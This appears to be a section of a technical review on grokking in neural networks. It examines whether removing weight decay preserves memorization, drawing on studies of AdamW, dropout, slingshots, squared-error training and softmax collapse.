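Adam with an L2 penalty and AdamW are the same algorithm when λ = 0, so a single run without weight decay serves as the comparison for both. They differ when λ > 0, so turning decay off removes a different effect from each.

Even for AdamW, λ has two meanings. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction λ, scaled only by a schedule factor. PyTorch's version shrinks them by ηλ, where η is the learning rate, as Kosson and colleagues point out. At η = 0.001, λ = 1 in PyTorch therefore gives the same shrinkage as λ = 0.001 in the original.

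A penalty inside the loss differs in a more fundamental way. Leaving out momentum and a small constant, Adam with an L2 penalty updates each weight by

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ)/√v

where v is a running average of the square of the sum in brackets. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ is 0.01, and that their loss gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 1 for one weight and 0.1 for the other. The penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. After the division, it shrinks the first weight by about 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η, ten times as much. AdamW would shrink both by 0.01η. The first weight therefore largely escapes the pressure, even if it belongs to the transient solution.

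The distortion changes over the run. Once the network has fitted its data, the loss gradients can become much smaller than λθ. The running average v then consists mostly of (λθ)², so the ratio λθ/√v approaches 1 or −1. Each weight moves toward zero by about η per step, whatever the value of λ, until the loss gradient grows enough to counteract the shrinking. Halving λ therefore does not halve the speed of shrinking in this regime. The first-passage law's prediction that halving λ doubles the delay depends on weights shrinking in proportion to ηλ, so it does not carry over to experiments with Adam and an L2 penalty.

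Removing an L2 penalty from an Adam run can also change which parts of the network learn fastest. With the penalty, the equilibrium angle depends on the size of the gradient, which varies from layer to layer. In the best such run of an 18-layer image classifier, Kosson and colleagues found that some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others, equivalent to a roughly 1,000-fold difference in learning rate. Under AdamW, the layers turned at similar speeds.

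The two methods can also settle at different solutions. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, its solution meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. At λ = 1, this limits each weight's magnitude to 1 but creates no preference for a smaller Euclidean norm within that limit. Their version of AdamW omits ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) keeps ε and finds a faint preference for small norm. When the weights θ are small compared with 1/λ, AdamW settles where ελθ balances the loss gradient, as would an L2 penalty of strength ελ. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, λ = 1 in AdamW corresponds to an L2 strength of only 10⁻⁸.

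Both results describe the point where training settles without sampling noise, and a grokking run may switch solutions long before it reaches that point. AdamW at λ = 1 can shrink weights quickly during training and still impose almost no norm penalty at the end. Whether λ = 1 in Nanda and colleagues' experiments puts more pressure on the norm than a given L2 strength in Singh and colleagues' experiments therefore depends on the gradients and the stage of training.

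A useful control is to train the same network with both methods, choosing each λ so that the total norm falls at about the same rate after the network has fitted its data. The experimenter should also record how much of each layer's movement comes from the decay or penalty term. If the transient solution fades under one method and persists under the other, how the pressure is spread over the weights matters, and a result from one method may not apply to the other.

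### Noise and stability

Most training runs compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes the updates noisy. The noise shrinks as a classifier's loss approaches zero, because the gradients of the individual examples shrink too. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay sustains the noise by holding down the weight norm, which keeps the loss from falling as far. They conjecture that this noise pushes the network toward solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

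Their experiments with image classifiers support this. Sensitivity fell as ηλ rose. Runs with the same λ but different initial learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight norm, yet their test errors differed. The final norm therefore did not determine how well these networks generalized. In a similar setting, removing decay would remove both the norm pressure and the noise, so either change could explain why a transient solution persists.

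Removing decay can also make a run diverge. Large models often train in bfloat16, a number format that stores fractions with 7 bits instead of the 23 in standard float32. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 in bfloat16 at a learning rate of 0.001, and all three runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover. The runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 stayed stable, as did training without decay in float32. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. Divergence can destroy a transient solution at λ = 0, and an experimenter who looks only at accuracy might take this as evidence that the solution fades without decay.

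In networks with normalization, strong decay can itself cause instability. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, explain this through the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. For weights that feed into a normalization layer, curvature grows as 1/‖w‖² when the norm shrinks. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the largest curvature exceeds 2. If ρ is the largest curvature at norm 1, training is stable only while

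‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 50, for example, the critical norm is 0.5. Below it, the loss can jump suddenly, which is called a loss spike. Li and colleagues found more spikes under stronger decay in a transformer with 187 million weights and in a 50-layer image classifier. Small networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern only when they had normalization layers. In the normalized networks trained on the synthetic and digit tasks, pronounced spikes coincided with periods when the weight norm stayed below a closely related threshold, computed from the curvature along the gradient.

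Li and colleagues did not study transient solutions, so it is an open question whether such a spike can trigger a change of solution. If it can, removing weight decay would preserve the earlier solution by preventing the spike, and the result would look the same as if norm pressure had caused the change.

Detecting these effects takes several control runs. Repeating the λ = 0 run in float32 shows whether low precision caused the fading, and training on the full dataset at every step, both with and without decay, removes the sampling noise. To test the role of spikes, the experimenter can keep decay on but exempt the weights that feed into normalization layers. Li and colleagues similarly switched off decay for the feed-forward blocks of their transformer, which made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss. The transient solution might persist under this partial decay but fade right after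 a spike when decay applies to all the weights. If so, instability is a more likely cause than a difference in norm between the two solutions.

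## Grokking experiments in which memorization persists without weight decay

If weight decay is what ends memorization, a network that groks with weight decay should keep its memorizing solution when trained without it (λ = 0). Experiments with transformers, simpler networks and even a linear model are consistent with this prediction, but only some include a run at λ = 0. The others lower λ until grokking disappears, and it might still have happened in a longer run.

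### Modular addition at λ = 0

In the best-known result, Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, and the models generalized after about 10,000 steps with weight decay of λ = 1. When trained without weight decay or any other regularization, the models fitted the training data but did not grok. Nanda and colleagues show one such run and call it typical.

They also used their frequency-deletion test, whose result they call excluded loss, to check whether the rule on the circle was forming without yet affecting test accuracy. At λ = 1, excluded loss rose between about step 1,400 and step 9,400, while test loss hardly changed. At λ = 0, excluded loss did not rise, which Nanda and colleagues took as a sign that the rule did not form at all.

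That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurement. Without decay, the logits from memorization keep growing under cross-entropy, so a weak version of the rule could exist but contribute too little for deleting it to noticeably change the loss. The rule's frequencies also differ between seeds, and there is no list of frequencies to delete for a network that never generalizes. Restricted loss, which keeps only the rule's frequencies, would be a more sensitive test. In the runs with decay, it started to fall before the test loss did, but the curves for the λ = 0 run show only training, test and excluded loss.

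Training length also matters. Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps, which is four times as long as grokking took at λ = 1 but far shorter than Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay.

These networks also grokked when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which sets each neuron to zero with probability p at every step and scales the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p). They tried p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with three seeds each, and all three seeds grokked at both 0.2 and 0.5. Memorization can therefore fade in these networks at λ = 0 when dropout disrupts it.

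Dropout may still exert norm pressure of an implicit kind. In a linear model with squared error, dropping the inputs at random gives an expected loss of

(y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + (p/(1 − p)) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

where y is the correct answer. The second term is an L2 penalty in which each weight counts in proportion to the square of its input. A transformer is not linear, so the formula only suggests how dropout could favor small weights. Nanda and colleagues offer a different explanation, that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the rule on the circle requires.

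They also tried an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and saw no grokking at strengths of 1, 10 or 100. They suggest that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons and so prevents the rule from forming. If so, not every kind of pressure toward small weights leads to grokking. But these strengths are all very large compared with typical loss gradients, so the penalty may instead have stopped the networks from learning.

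The strength of weight decay affected when grokking occurred, but the published step counts contradict the accompanying text. The appendix and the caption of the corresponding plot both state that smaller λ slows grokking and larger λ speeds it up. Yet the same sentence in the appendix gives about 3,000 steps at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1, and 20,000 at λ = 3. The counts for λ = 0.3 and λ = 3 are probably swapped. Reversing them would make the time to grok roughly inversely proportional to λ, as the first-passage law predicts.

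Removing weight decay can preserve memorization only if a network memorizes before it generalizes, which depends on the amount of training data. Networks that saw 60% or more of the sums modulo 113 generalized at once, as did networks that saw 30% of the sums modulo 401. Networks that saw 30% of the far fewer sums modulo 53 never generalized with a weight decay of λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorizing so few sums requires only a small weight norm, so that only strong decay favors the general rule. In Varma and colleagues' theory, however, λ affects how fast a network switches solutions but not which solution it ends up with, which would mean that the runs at λ = 1 were too short.

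### Loss as a function of the norm

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking by plotting loss against the weight norm. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) describes this idea as a mismatch between two curves. The training loss is roughly L-shaped, since it is high when the norm is too small to fit the examples and low at every larger norm. The test loss is roughly U-shaped, since it is low only over a middle range of norms. In weight space, this range is a spherical shell, which Liu and colleagues call the Goldilocks zone.

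According to the summary of this account in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023), a network with large weights quickly fits its training data outside the shell, and regularization then slowly moves it inward. The delay in generalization is the time it takes to reach the shell. A network that starts inside the shell should generalize without a delay, while excessive weight decay should carry a network past the shell to norms too small to fit the training data.

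Along the flat part of the L, the training loss does not push the norm down. Under cross-entropy, the loss even falls slightly as the norm grows, so the weights tend to grow and the network drifts away from the shell. The account therefore predicts that, if the norm alone determined whether a network generalizes, one that starts outside the shell would never grok at λ = 0.

But many weight settings have the same norm, including both memorizing and general solutions. Uniformly shrinking a memorizing network often leaves its answers unchanged, so shrinking it into the shell would not make it generalize. The U therefore describes only the weights that training tends to find at each norm. Miller and colleagues think that requiring a spherical shell is too strict and suspect that the real geometry is more complicated.

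### A linear model that memorizes permanently

Miller and colleagues trained a model simple enough to analyze by hand, and saw grokking with an L2 penalty but not without it. The model has four weights and predicts from x, x², x³ and sin(100x), the last three of which are distractions. They trained it on two points with squared error and used the sign of the output as the predicted class. To get clear grokking, they had to start the weight on x at 0.0005 and the weight on each distraction at 0.9. With the penalty, validation accuracy over five random datasets stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and nearly matched it by epoch 2,000.

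In this case, there is no need to extrapolate from a finite run. For a linear model with weights w, input x and correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error is

2(w·x − y)x

which is always a multiple of the input. Two training points can therefore move the four weights only within the plane that the two input vectors span. The part of w perpendicular to this plane has no effect on the training predictions and gets no gradient. At λ = 0 it keeps its initial value forever, however long training lasts. With an L2 penalty it shrinks by a fixed fraction per step until it is negligible. This leftover part comes from the initial weights, which Miller and colleagues had placed almost entirely on the distractions, and it affects predictions on new points.

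The linear model is the clearest case in which removing the penalty preserves memorization, but this result depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the weights within the plane would keep growing after the model had classified both points correctly, and would eventually outweigh the leftover part outside the plane. The model could then generalize late even without a penalty. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current weights in a more complicated way, so there need not be any direction in which the weights never change during training.

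Miller and colleagues also removed the complexity term from two Gaussian process classifiers, which predict from the similarity between inputs, and again saw no grokking. That term does not measure a weight norm, so the result supports the broader idea that grokking can happen wherever a model reduces first its error and then its complexity. They do not claim that every case of grokking works this way.

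### Sweeps across values of λ

Most of the recent evidence comes from sweeps, in which researchers train many networks that differ only in λ and the random seed. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the sums modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, with three seeds at each λ. The table below shows the delays for a four-layer network without attention, trained by gradient descent with momentum. The last column is the mean delay multiplied by λ.

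| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |

The product barely changes over a twentyfold range of λ, so the delay is nearly inversely proportional to the strength of decay. At λ = 0.00001, the same pattern implies a delay of about two million steps, five times as long as the runs. The failure of all three seeds at this value is therefore no evidence that they would never have grokked. At λ = 0.00005, the expected delay is about 440,000 steps, slightly longer than the runs, and one of the three seeds grokked before its run ended. At λ = 0.002, decay was so strong that the networks could not memorize the training set.

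Manir and Rupa's transformer, trained with AdamW, did not grok within 400,000 steps at λ = 0.01. Its mean delay at λ = 0.1 was about 203,000 steps, so if delay were inversely proportional to λ, the delay at λ = 0.01 would again be about two million steps. The delay was about 35,000 steps at λ = 0.5, 44,000 at λ = 1, 65,000 at λ = 2 and 24,000 at λ = 5. These differences are hard to interpret with only three seeds at each value, but increasing λ tenfold from 0.5 to 5 clearly did not shorten the delay tenfold.

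The random seed alone can greatly change the grokking delay. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network with five seeds, all at weight decay λ = 0.002. Four runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within 400,000. If an experimenter had tried only the fifth seed at λ = 0, without a matching run with decay, its failure to grok would have looked like an effect of removing decay.

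In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained a four-layer transformer 210 times on half the sums modulo 97 and fitted the probability of grokking as a function of log λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Verma put the boundary between memorization and grokking at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, about 90% to 100% of runs grokked, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs (passes through the training data). At λ = 10, the attention heads all settled on the same pattern and the network did not generalize.

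The boundary depends on how long the networks train, as Verma's own derivation makes clear. The derivation assumes that a network groks once its norm has completed a share p of its fall toward a final value. For the norm to get that far within a training time T, λ must be at least

λ_c = −ln(1 − p)/(ηκT)

where η is the learning rate and κ is a correction for the optimizer. Doubling T halves the boundary. With p = 0.99, T = 20,000 epochs and κ = 18.6, the formula gives 0.0124, within the interval from the experiments. The agreement is loose, because p = 0.95 would give 0.0081, outside the interval, and the estimates of κ from the early part of training ranged from 8.1 to 19.2 across five seeds.

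The value of 18.6 also seems to conflict with Truong and colleagues' finding that AdamW shrinks the norm more slowly than decay alone. Much of the difference appears to arise because Verma measured time in epochs. Verma used batches of 512 from about 4,700 training sums, so an epoch takes about ten steps, and measuring time in steps would reduce κ to about 1.9. Verma also fitted a curve that levels off, which may explain some of the remaining difference, since fitting such a curve raised the rate in Truong and colleagues' work too.

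Other runs in Verma's study grokked below the boundary. In a separate experiment, all ten control runs at λ = 0.015 grokked, although the fitted probability of grokking there is slightly below one half. In another set, covering four arithmetic operations and two network sizes, 7 of 40 runs grokked within 10,000 epochs at λ = 0.003. Verma also fits the time to grok with a power of λ − λ_c, which makes it infinite at the boundary. The chosen formula assumes this divergence, and the runs that grokked below the boundary are evidence against it.

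The boundary also varies between architectures. In runs of 10,000 epochs on addition, Verma estimated it at 0.0511 for a four-layer network without attention, 0.0365 for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time), and 0.0144 for Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. A value of λ that is too weak for one network can therefore be enough for another. The fit uses the logarithm of λ, which is undefined at zero, so none of these estimates includes runs without weight decay.

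Weight decay did not always make the general solution permanent either. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs at four values of λ between 0.1 and 2, and four of them no longer generalized by the end. In one long run at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46%. If weight decay simply moved networks to the solution with the smallest norm, and that were the general solution, these networks should have kept it.

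### A small transformer with some grokking at λ = 0

Ootani's sweep does include λ = 0, with mixed results there. Ootani took a transformer with only 11,856 weights, already trained on a small amount of ordinary text, and trained it further on 80 of the 100 sums of two digits modulo 10. A run counted as grokked if its accuracy on the held-out sums reached 70% at any point. By this measure, 20% of runs grokked at λ = 0, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1.

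Ootani reports ten seeds for each value of λ, but ten runs cannot produce a grokking rate of 27%. That figure matches a different experiment in the same study, in which 81 of 300 seeds grokked at λ = 0.01. The difference between 2 of 10 seeds at λ = 0 and 9 of 10 at λ = 0.1 is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 20% and 27% could easily be chance.

The learning rate and the length of the runs help explain why λ = 0.01 had so little effect. At a learning rate of 0.003 and five steps per epoch, a run of 1,500 epochs has 7,500 steps. Without any gradient, decay over that many steps would reduce the norm by only about 20% at λ = 0.01, compared with about 90% at λ = 0.1. A run at λ = 0.01 is therefore close to one without decay. At λ = 1, the average of the best held-out accuracies was 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so decay had prevented learning.

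Ootani sees this rise and fall as reproducing the pattern that *Omnigrok* predicts. But it is weak evidence for the shell, because very strong decay stops a network from learning under any explanation. The rise from 20% to 90% is more informative, but it may not reflect the removal of a memorizing solution. In the runs at λ = 0.1, accuracy on the training sums exceeded accuracy on the held-out sums by at most a few tenths during the transition, and there was no long period of memorization. Decay may have kept most of these networks from settling into memorization, which is different from ending it later.

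Ootani repeated the 300 runs at λ = 0.01 with one processor thread instead of four, which changes only the order in which numbers are added and therefore the rounding errors. Of the 300 seeds, 49 changed from grokking to not grokking or the reverse, though the total that grokked changed little, from 81 to 74. Near the boundary, two runs with the same seed can end differently for reasons unrelated to decay, so a removal test there needs to compare grokking rates across many seeds rather than a single pair of runs.

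### The norm at the switch

Measurements of the norm could strengthen the case for norm pressure by showing that the switch depends on reaching a particular norm. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square weight, ‖θ‖/√N for a network with N weights. In five networks of the same width, with one seed each, it was between 0.016 and 0.025 when test accuracy reached 99%, with a mean of 0.022, although the networks' delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Manir and Rupa conclude that the general solution becomes accessible below a characteristic norm that depends on the network's width.

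However, the norm in these runs fell quickly and then leveled off, and grokking came near the bottom of the fall, so any event late in training would happen at about the same norm. The transformer also switched at 0.025 with λ = 1 but at 0.016 with λ = 5. A fixed threshold would predict the same value for both, whereas stronger decay leads to a lower plateau.

The values look more alike as root-mean-square weights than as Euclidean norms. Based on the layer sizes that Manir and Rupa give, the transformer has about 2.8 times as many weights as the four-layer network without attention, so its Euclidean norm is 1.7 times as large at the same root-mean-square weight. The three networks without attention switched at a Euclidean norm ‖θ‖ of about 24 to 25, while the transformer switched at about 46 with λ = 1 and 29 with λ = 5.

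Manir and Rupa also argue that the speed at which the norm falls determines the delay. They compare two networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions that turn a neuron's input into its output. Both started at the same norm and switched at nearly the same norm, but the ReLU network took 180,000 steps and the GELU network took 26,000, a ratio of 6.9. However, the GELU network had twice as much weight decay. With equal decay it took 54,000 steps, which lowers the ratio to 3.3.

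Truong and colleagues' delays also suggest that the rate matters, since they followed ηλ closely but depended only weakly on how far the norm had to fall after memorization. It is less clear what sets the speed of the fall. Weight decay is equally strong in the ReLU and GELU networks when λ is the same. If momentum amplifies the decay term tenfold, as in the standard implementation of gradient descent, decay alone would bring either network from its initial norm to the norm at the switch in about 15,000 steps. Both networks took several times as long to grok. One possibility is that the norm reached that level early and the switch also depended on something else. Otherwise, the loss gradient must have kept the weights large until the network had found a solution that works with smaller ones, in which case the falling norm is partly a result of the switch.

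The total norm may also be too crude a measure. In the linear model of Miller and colleagues, the penalty mattered because it removed the part of the weights that the training examples could not correct. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar quantity, q, in networks trained on addition modulo 31, where q is the norm of the weights along directions in which small changes leave the training outputs unchanged. The paper compared nine training configurations with three seeds each. At the end of training, the average q was between 5.3 and 8.5 for configurations that grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that memorized.

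The networks that memorized without generalizing were trained with signals other than the ordinary gradient. One method, feedback alignment, replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random matrices, and another keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. These networks fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues argue that weight decay failed to clear the unconstrained directions because a signal that is not a true gradient can maintain weight there. If so, whether weight decay ends memorization depends on the rest of the training procedure.

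The separation in q fits the norm-pressure explanation better than a drop in the total norm does, because it concerns weights that the training data do not need. But Sager and colleagues measured q at the end of training, long after the networks that grokked had changed their solution, so a low q could be a consequence of generalizing. If q controlled the switch, it should also have predicted the outcome within a single learning method, and it did not.

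## Grokking experiments in which memorization fades without weight decay

Some networks lose their memorizing solution and learn the general rule even at λ = 0, so grokking does not always need explicit weight decay. In most of these experiments, though, something else replaced its effect, such as an unstable optimizer, a different loss or a teacher network. Rounding errors can also stop a network from learning at λ = 0, which preserves memorization for purely numerical reasons.

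### Slingshots under Adam

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of the division table modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training half by about step 300, but its accuracy on the other half began to rise only after 100,000 steps. Meanwhile, the norm of the last layer went through cycles, which they call slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew quickly while the training loss was low, then the loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, and the norm leveled off. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm was growing, then changed rapidly when the growth stopped, which is also when accuracy on unseen examples tended to jump.

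The proposed cause is that Adam takes nearly full-length steps even when the gradient is tiny, unless the constant ε in its divisor is large enough to shorten them. Thilak and colleagues show that a simplified version of Adam is guaranteed to converge on a bowl-shaped loss if the largest curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. At ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. They suggest that above the limit, a step can overshoot and move the weights into a different region.

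Raising ε should therefore prevent slingshots, and it did. Grokking also disappeared, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ the network did not generalize within 500,000 steps. Gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor grokking in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

But besides preventing slingshots, a larger ε shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small, so the network may simply have stopped learning. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the step is about 91% of its full length at ε = 10⁻⁸ and about 1% at ε = 10⁻⁵. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large ε ended learning in this way. Slingshots are not sufficient for grokking either, since some of Thilak and colleagues' runs had slingshots and did not grok.

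A slingshot interrupts the growth of the norm but does not necessarily reverse it, so it does not reliably lower the norm as weight decay would. Thilak and colleagues suspect that limiting the growth is what matters. In another experiment, they scaled the last layer's weights and inputs to length 1 and divided their product by 0.25, which kept every logit between −4 and 4. The transformer still grokked division, but without the instability.

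### Squared error and feature learning

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network on modular addition using plain gradient descent and squared error instead of Adam and cross-entropy, with no regularization. The network had one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. Trained on 49% of the sums modulo 97, it fitted them first and generalized suddenly much later.

Gromov could write down weights that solve the task. To add n and m modulo p, hidden neuron k computes

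(cos(2πkn/p + a) + cos(2πkm/p + b))²

where a and b are fixed phases. Multiplying out the square produces a term cos(2πk(n + m)/p + a + b), which depends only on the sum. The output weights for each candidate answer q form another cosine wave with phase a + b. Over many neurons, these waves reinforce each other when q equals n + m modulo p and largely cancel otherwise. Gradient descent found weights close to this pattern, so the network had learned much the same kind of rule as the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

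Here the remaining training loss, rather than weight decay, drove the network from memorization to the general rule. A network can classify every training example correctly and still have loss to reduce, because perfect accuracy requires only that the correct output be the largest, while squared error reaches zero only when the correct output is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0. Gromov argues that at some point the network can reduce its training loss further only by learning the right features. If so, the rule fits the training data better than memorization does, and the premise that they fit equally well is false. Regularization and adaptive optimizers still made grokking happen earlier and with less data, so weight decay can help even where it is not necessary.

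This result also qualifies the claim by Boursier and colleagues that regression cannot grok without weight decay, because Gromov's network changed its solution while the error was small but still positive.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general account of such cases. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. This happens when a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, for example because the initial weights are large or a large constant multiplies the output. In rich training, the features change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network first fits its data with its initial features and then learns better ones. On their account, the initial features must suit the task badly, the network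 must start in the lazy regime, and there must be enough data for it to generalize eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

Changing the initialization can then control the delay. *Position* (2025) lists several changes that remove it, including smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale and larger targets. Each makes the initial output smaller relative to the targets, so the network starts outside the lazy regime. Weight decay can also move a network out of this regime, but Kumar and colleagues' account does not require it.

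Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a similar sequence occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. An early bias leads training to a solution that overfits, and a late bias then corrects it. In their main results, weight decay supplies the late bias, so the proofs do not provide an example at λ = 0. But they add that margin maximization or a drift toward flatter regions of the loss could have the same effect, though perhaps with a less sharp transition. Boursier and colleagues likewise describe the transition without decay as later and more gradual.

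Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, did not replace weight decay in at least one network. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 grokked in all five runs with weight decay and in none of five without regularization. It also did not grok in any of the 25 runs with sharpness-aware minimization alone, which covered five strengths, and mean validation accuracy in those runs was between 31% and 43%.

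### A linear model with a delay but no change of solution

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports a grokking delay without weight decay (λ = 0) in a model that never switches solutions. A linear student learns to imitate a linear teacher from random inputs by gradient descent on squared error. A prediction counts as correct when its error is below a fixed threshold, so accuracy can rise suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly.

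Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1, the training and test losses both eventually fall roughly as e^(−4η(1−√r)²t), but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time it takes the test loss to make up this factor, which for a strict threshold is

delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

At η = 0.01, this gives about 720 steps when r = 0.5 and about 56,000 when r = 0.9. The student moves steadily toward the teacher, with no sudden change when accuracy jumps. Levi and colleagues therefore call grokking in this model an artifact of how accuracy is defined. The model is a counterexample to the claim that every grokking delay requires weight decay, but it contains no transient solution, so there is no fading for norm pressure to explain.

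When r is above 1, the training examples do not constrain all of the student's weights, as in the linear model of Miller and colleagues. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the test loss then levels off above zero, and lowering it further requires decay. When r is below 1, decay can do slight harm, because it pulls the student away from the teacher and leaves a small permanent error.

### How rounding can stop learning

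Prieto and colleagues found a reason for failures at λ = 0 that does not involve a preference between solutions. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum. To avoid huge numbers, software first subtracts the largest logit. If there are two possible answers and the correct one leads by m, the sum is 1 + e^(−m), the loss is the logarithm of this sum, and the gradient with respect to the correct logit is

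1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

In float32, the representable numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. When m is 15, e^(−m) is about 0.00000031, so the sum 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1.00000036 and the loss stays positive. When m is 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004, which is less than half the spacing, so the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then log 1 = 0, and the gradient for the correct logit is 1/1 − 1 = 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

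In exact arithmetic, the gradient at m = 17 would be about −0.00000004. Adam can turn a gradient that small into a substantial step, but not a gradient of zero. The gradient for the wrong answer stays nonzero because float32 can store very small numbers near zero. To check whether losing only the correct answer's gradient is enough to stop learning, Prieto and colleagues removed it from a network that was partway through generalizing, and the network stopped making progress.

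Higher precision postpones the collapse. With two possible answers, the collapse begins at a lead of about 17 in float32 and about 37 in float64, which stores more digits. But a larger lead still lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the network can eventually reach the higher limit too.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples affected by collapse. On larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. When they trained on 40% of the sums, collapse came before test accuracy had improved. From the accuracy curves alone, this would look like a bias toward memorization. The same thing happened with gradient descent when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, so Adam was not the cause.

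Plain gradient descent has a further rounding problem. If an update is much smaller than its weight, the weight rounds back to its old value. For example, subtracting 0.00000001 from a weight of 0.6 in float32 leaves the weight unchanged. Prieto and colleagues saw a growing share of updates disappear this way as training gradients shrank.

### Preventing collapse at λ = 0

Prieto and colleagues trace the large logits to a part of the gradient that only rescales the weights. This rescaling lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any answers. After the networks had fitted their data, the updates aligned closely with the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer (1 would mean the same direction).

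They tested this explanation with two changes to training, both at λ = 0. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With logits of 17 and 0, StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, so training can still reduce the loss. The network that had been stuck at 40% of the sums now grokked, as did networks on other standard grokking tasks. Their weight norms rose substantially while they generalized. The output weights of a network trained this way on modular addition showed a few dominant frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' networks. Prieto and colleagues call this check superficial.

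The second change, which they call ⊥Grad, removes the rescaling part of the gradient before each update:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L/‖θ‖²)θ

If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−1, −2), the update uses only the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights, (0.32, −0.24). With this change, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This supports the idea that rescaling causes the delay. The StableMax runs show a memorizing solution fading at λ = 0, but this run does not, because it had no period of memorization.

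Besides reducing rounding errors, however, StableMax changes the shape of the loss and leaves much larger gradients after the network fits the data. Raising the precision is the cleaner intervention, and it allowed further progress on some datasets but did not produce grokking at 40%. Adding the size of the logits to the loss led to grokking. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence, prevented collapse but not all of the errors on unseen sums. Avoiding collapse is therefore sometimes necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

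Turning off weight decay for the removal test also removes a limit on the logits. Memorization may then persist because the network can no longer learn, in which case a longer run would not help. Even weak decay can reverse this by shrinking the weights until the gradients return. Prieto and colleagues observed this with 200 images of handwritten digits and enlarged initial weights. Without decay, collapse eventually affected every training example and learning stopped. With decay, the weight norm fell, the share of affected examples dropped from 100%, and test accuracy rose.

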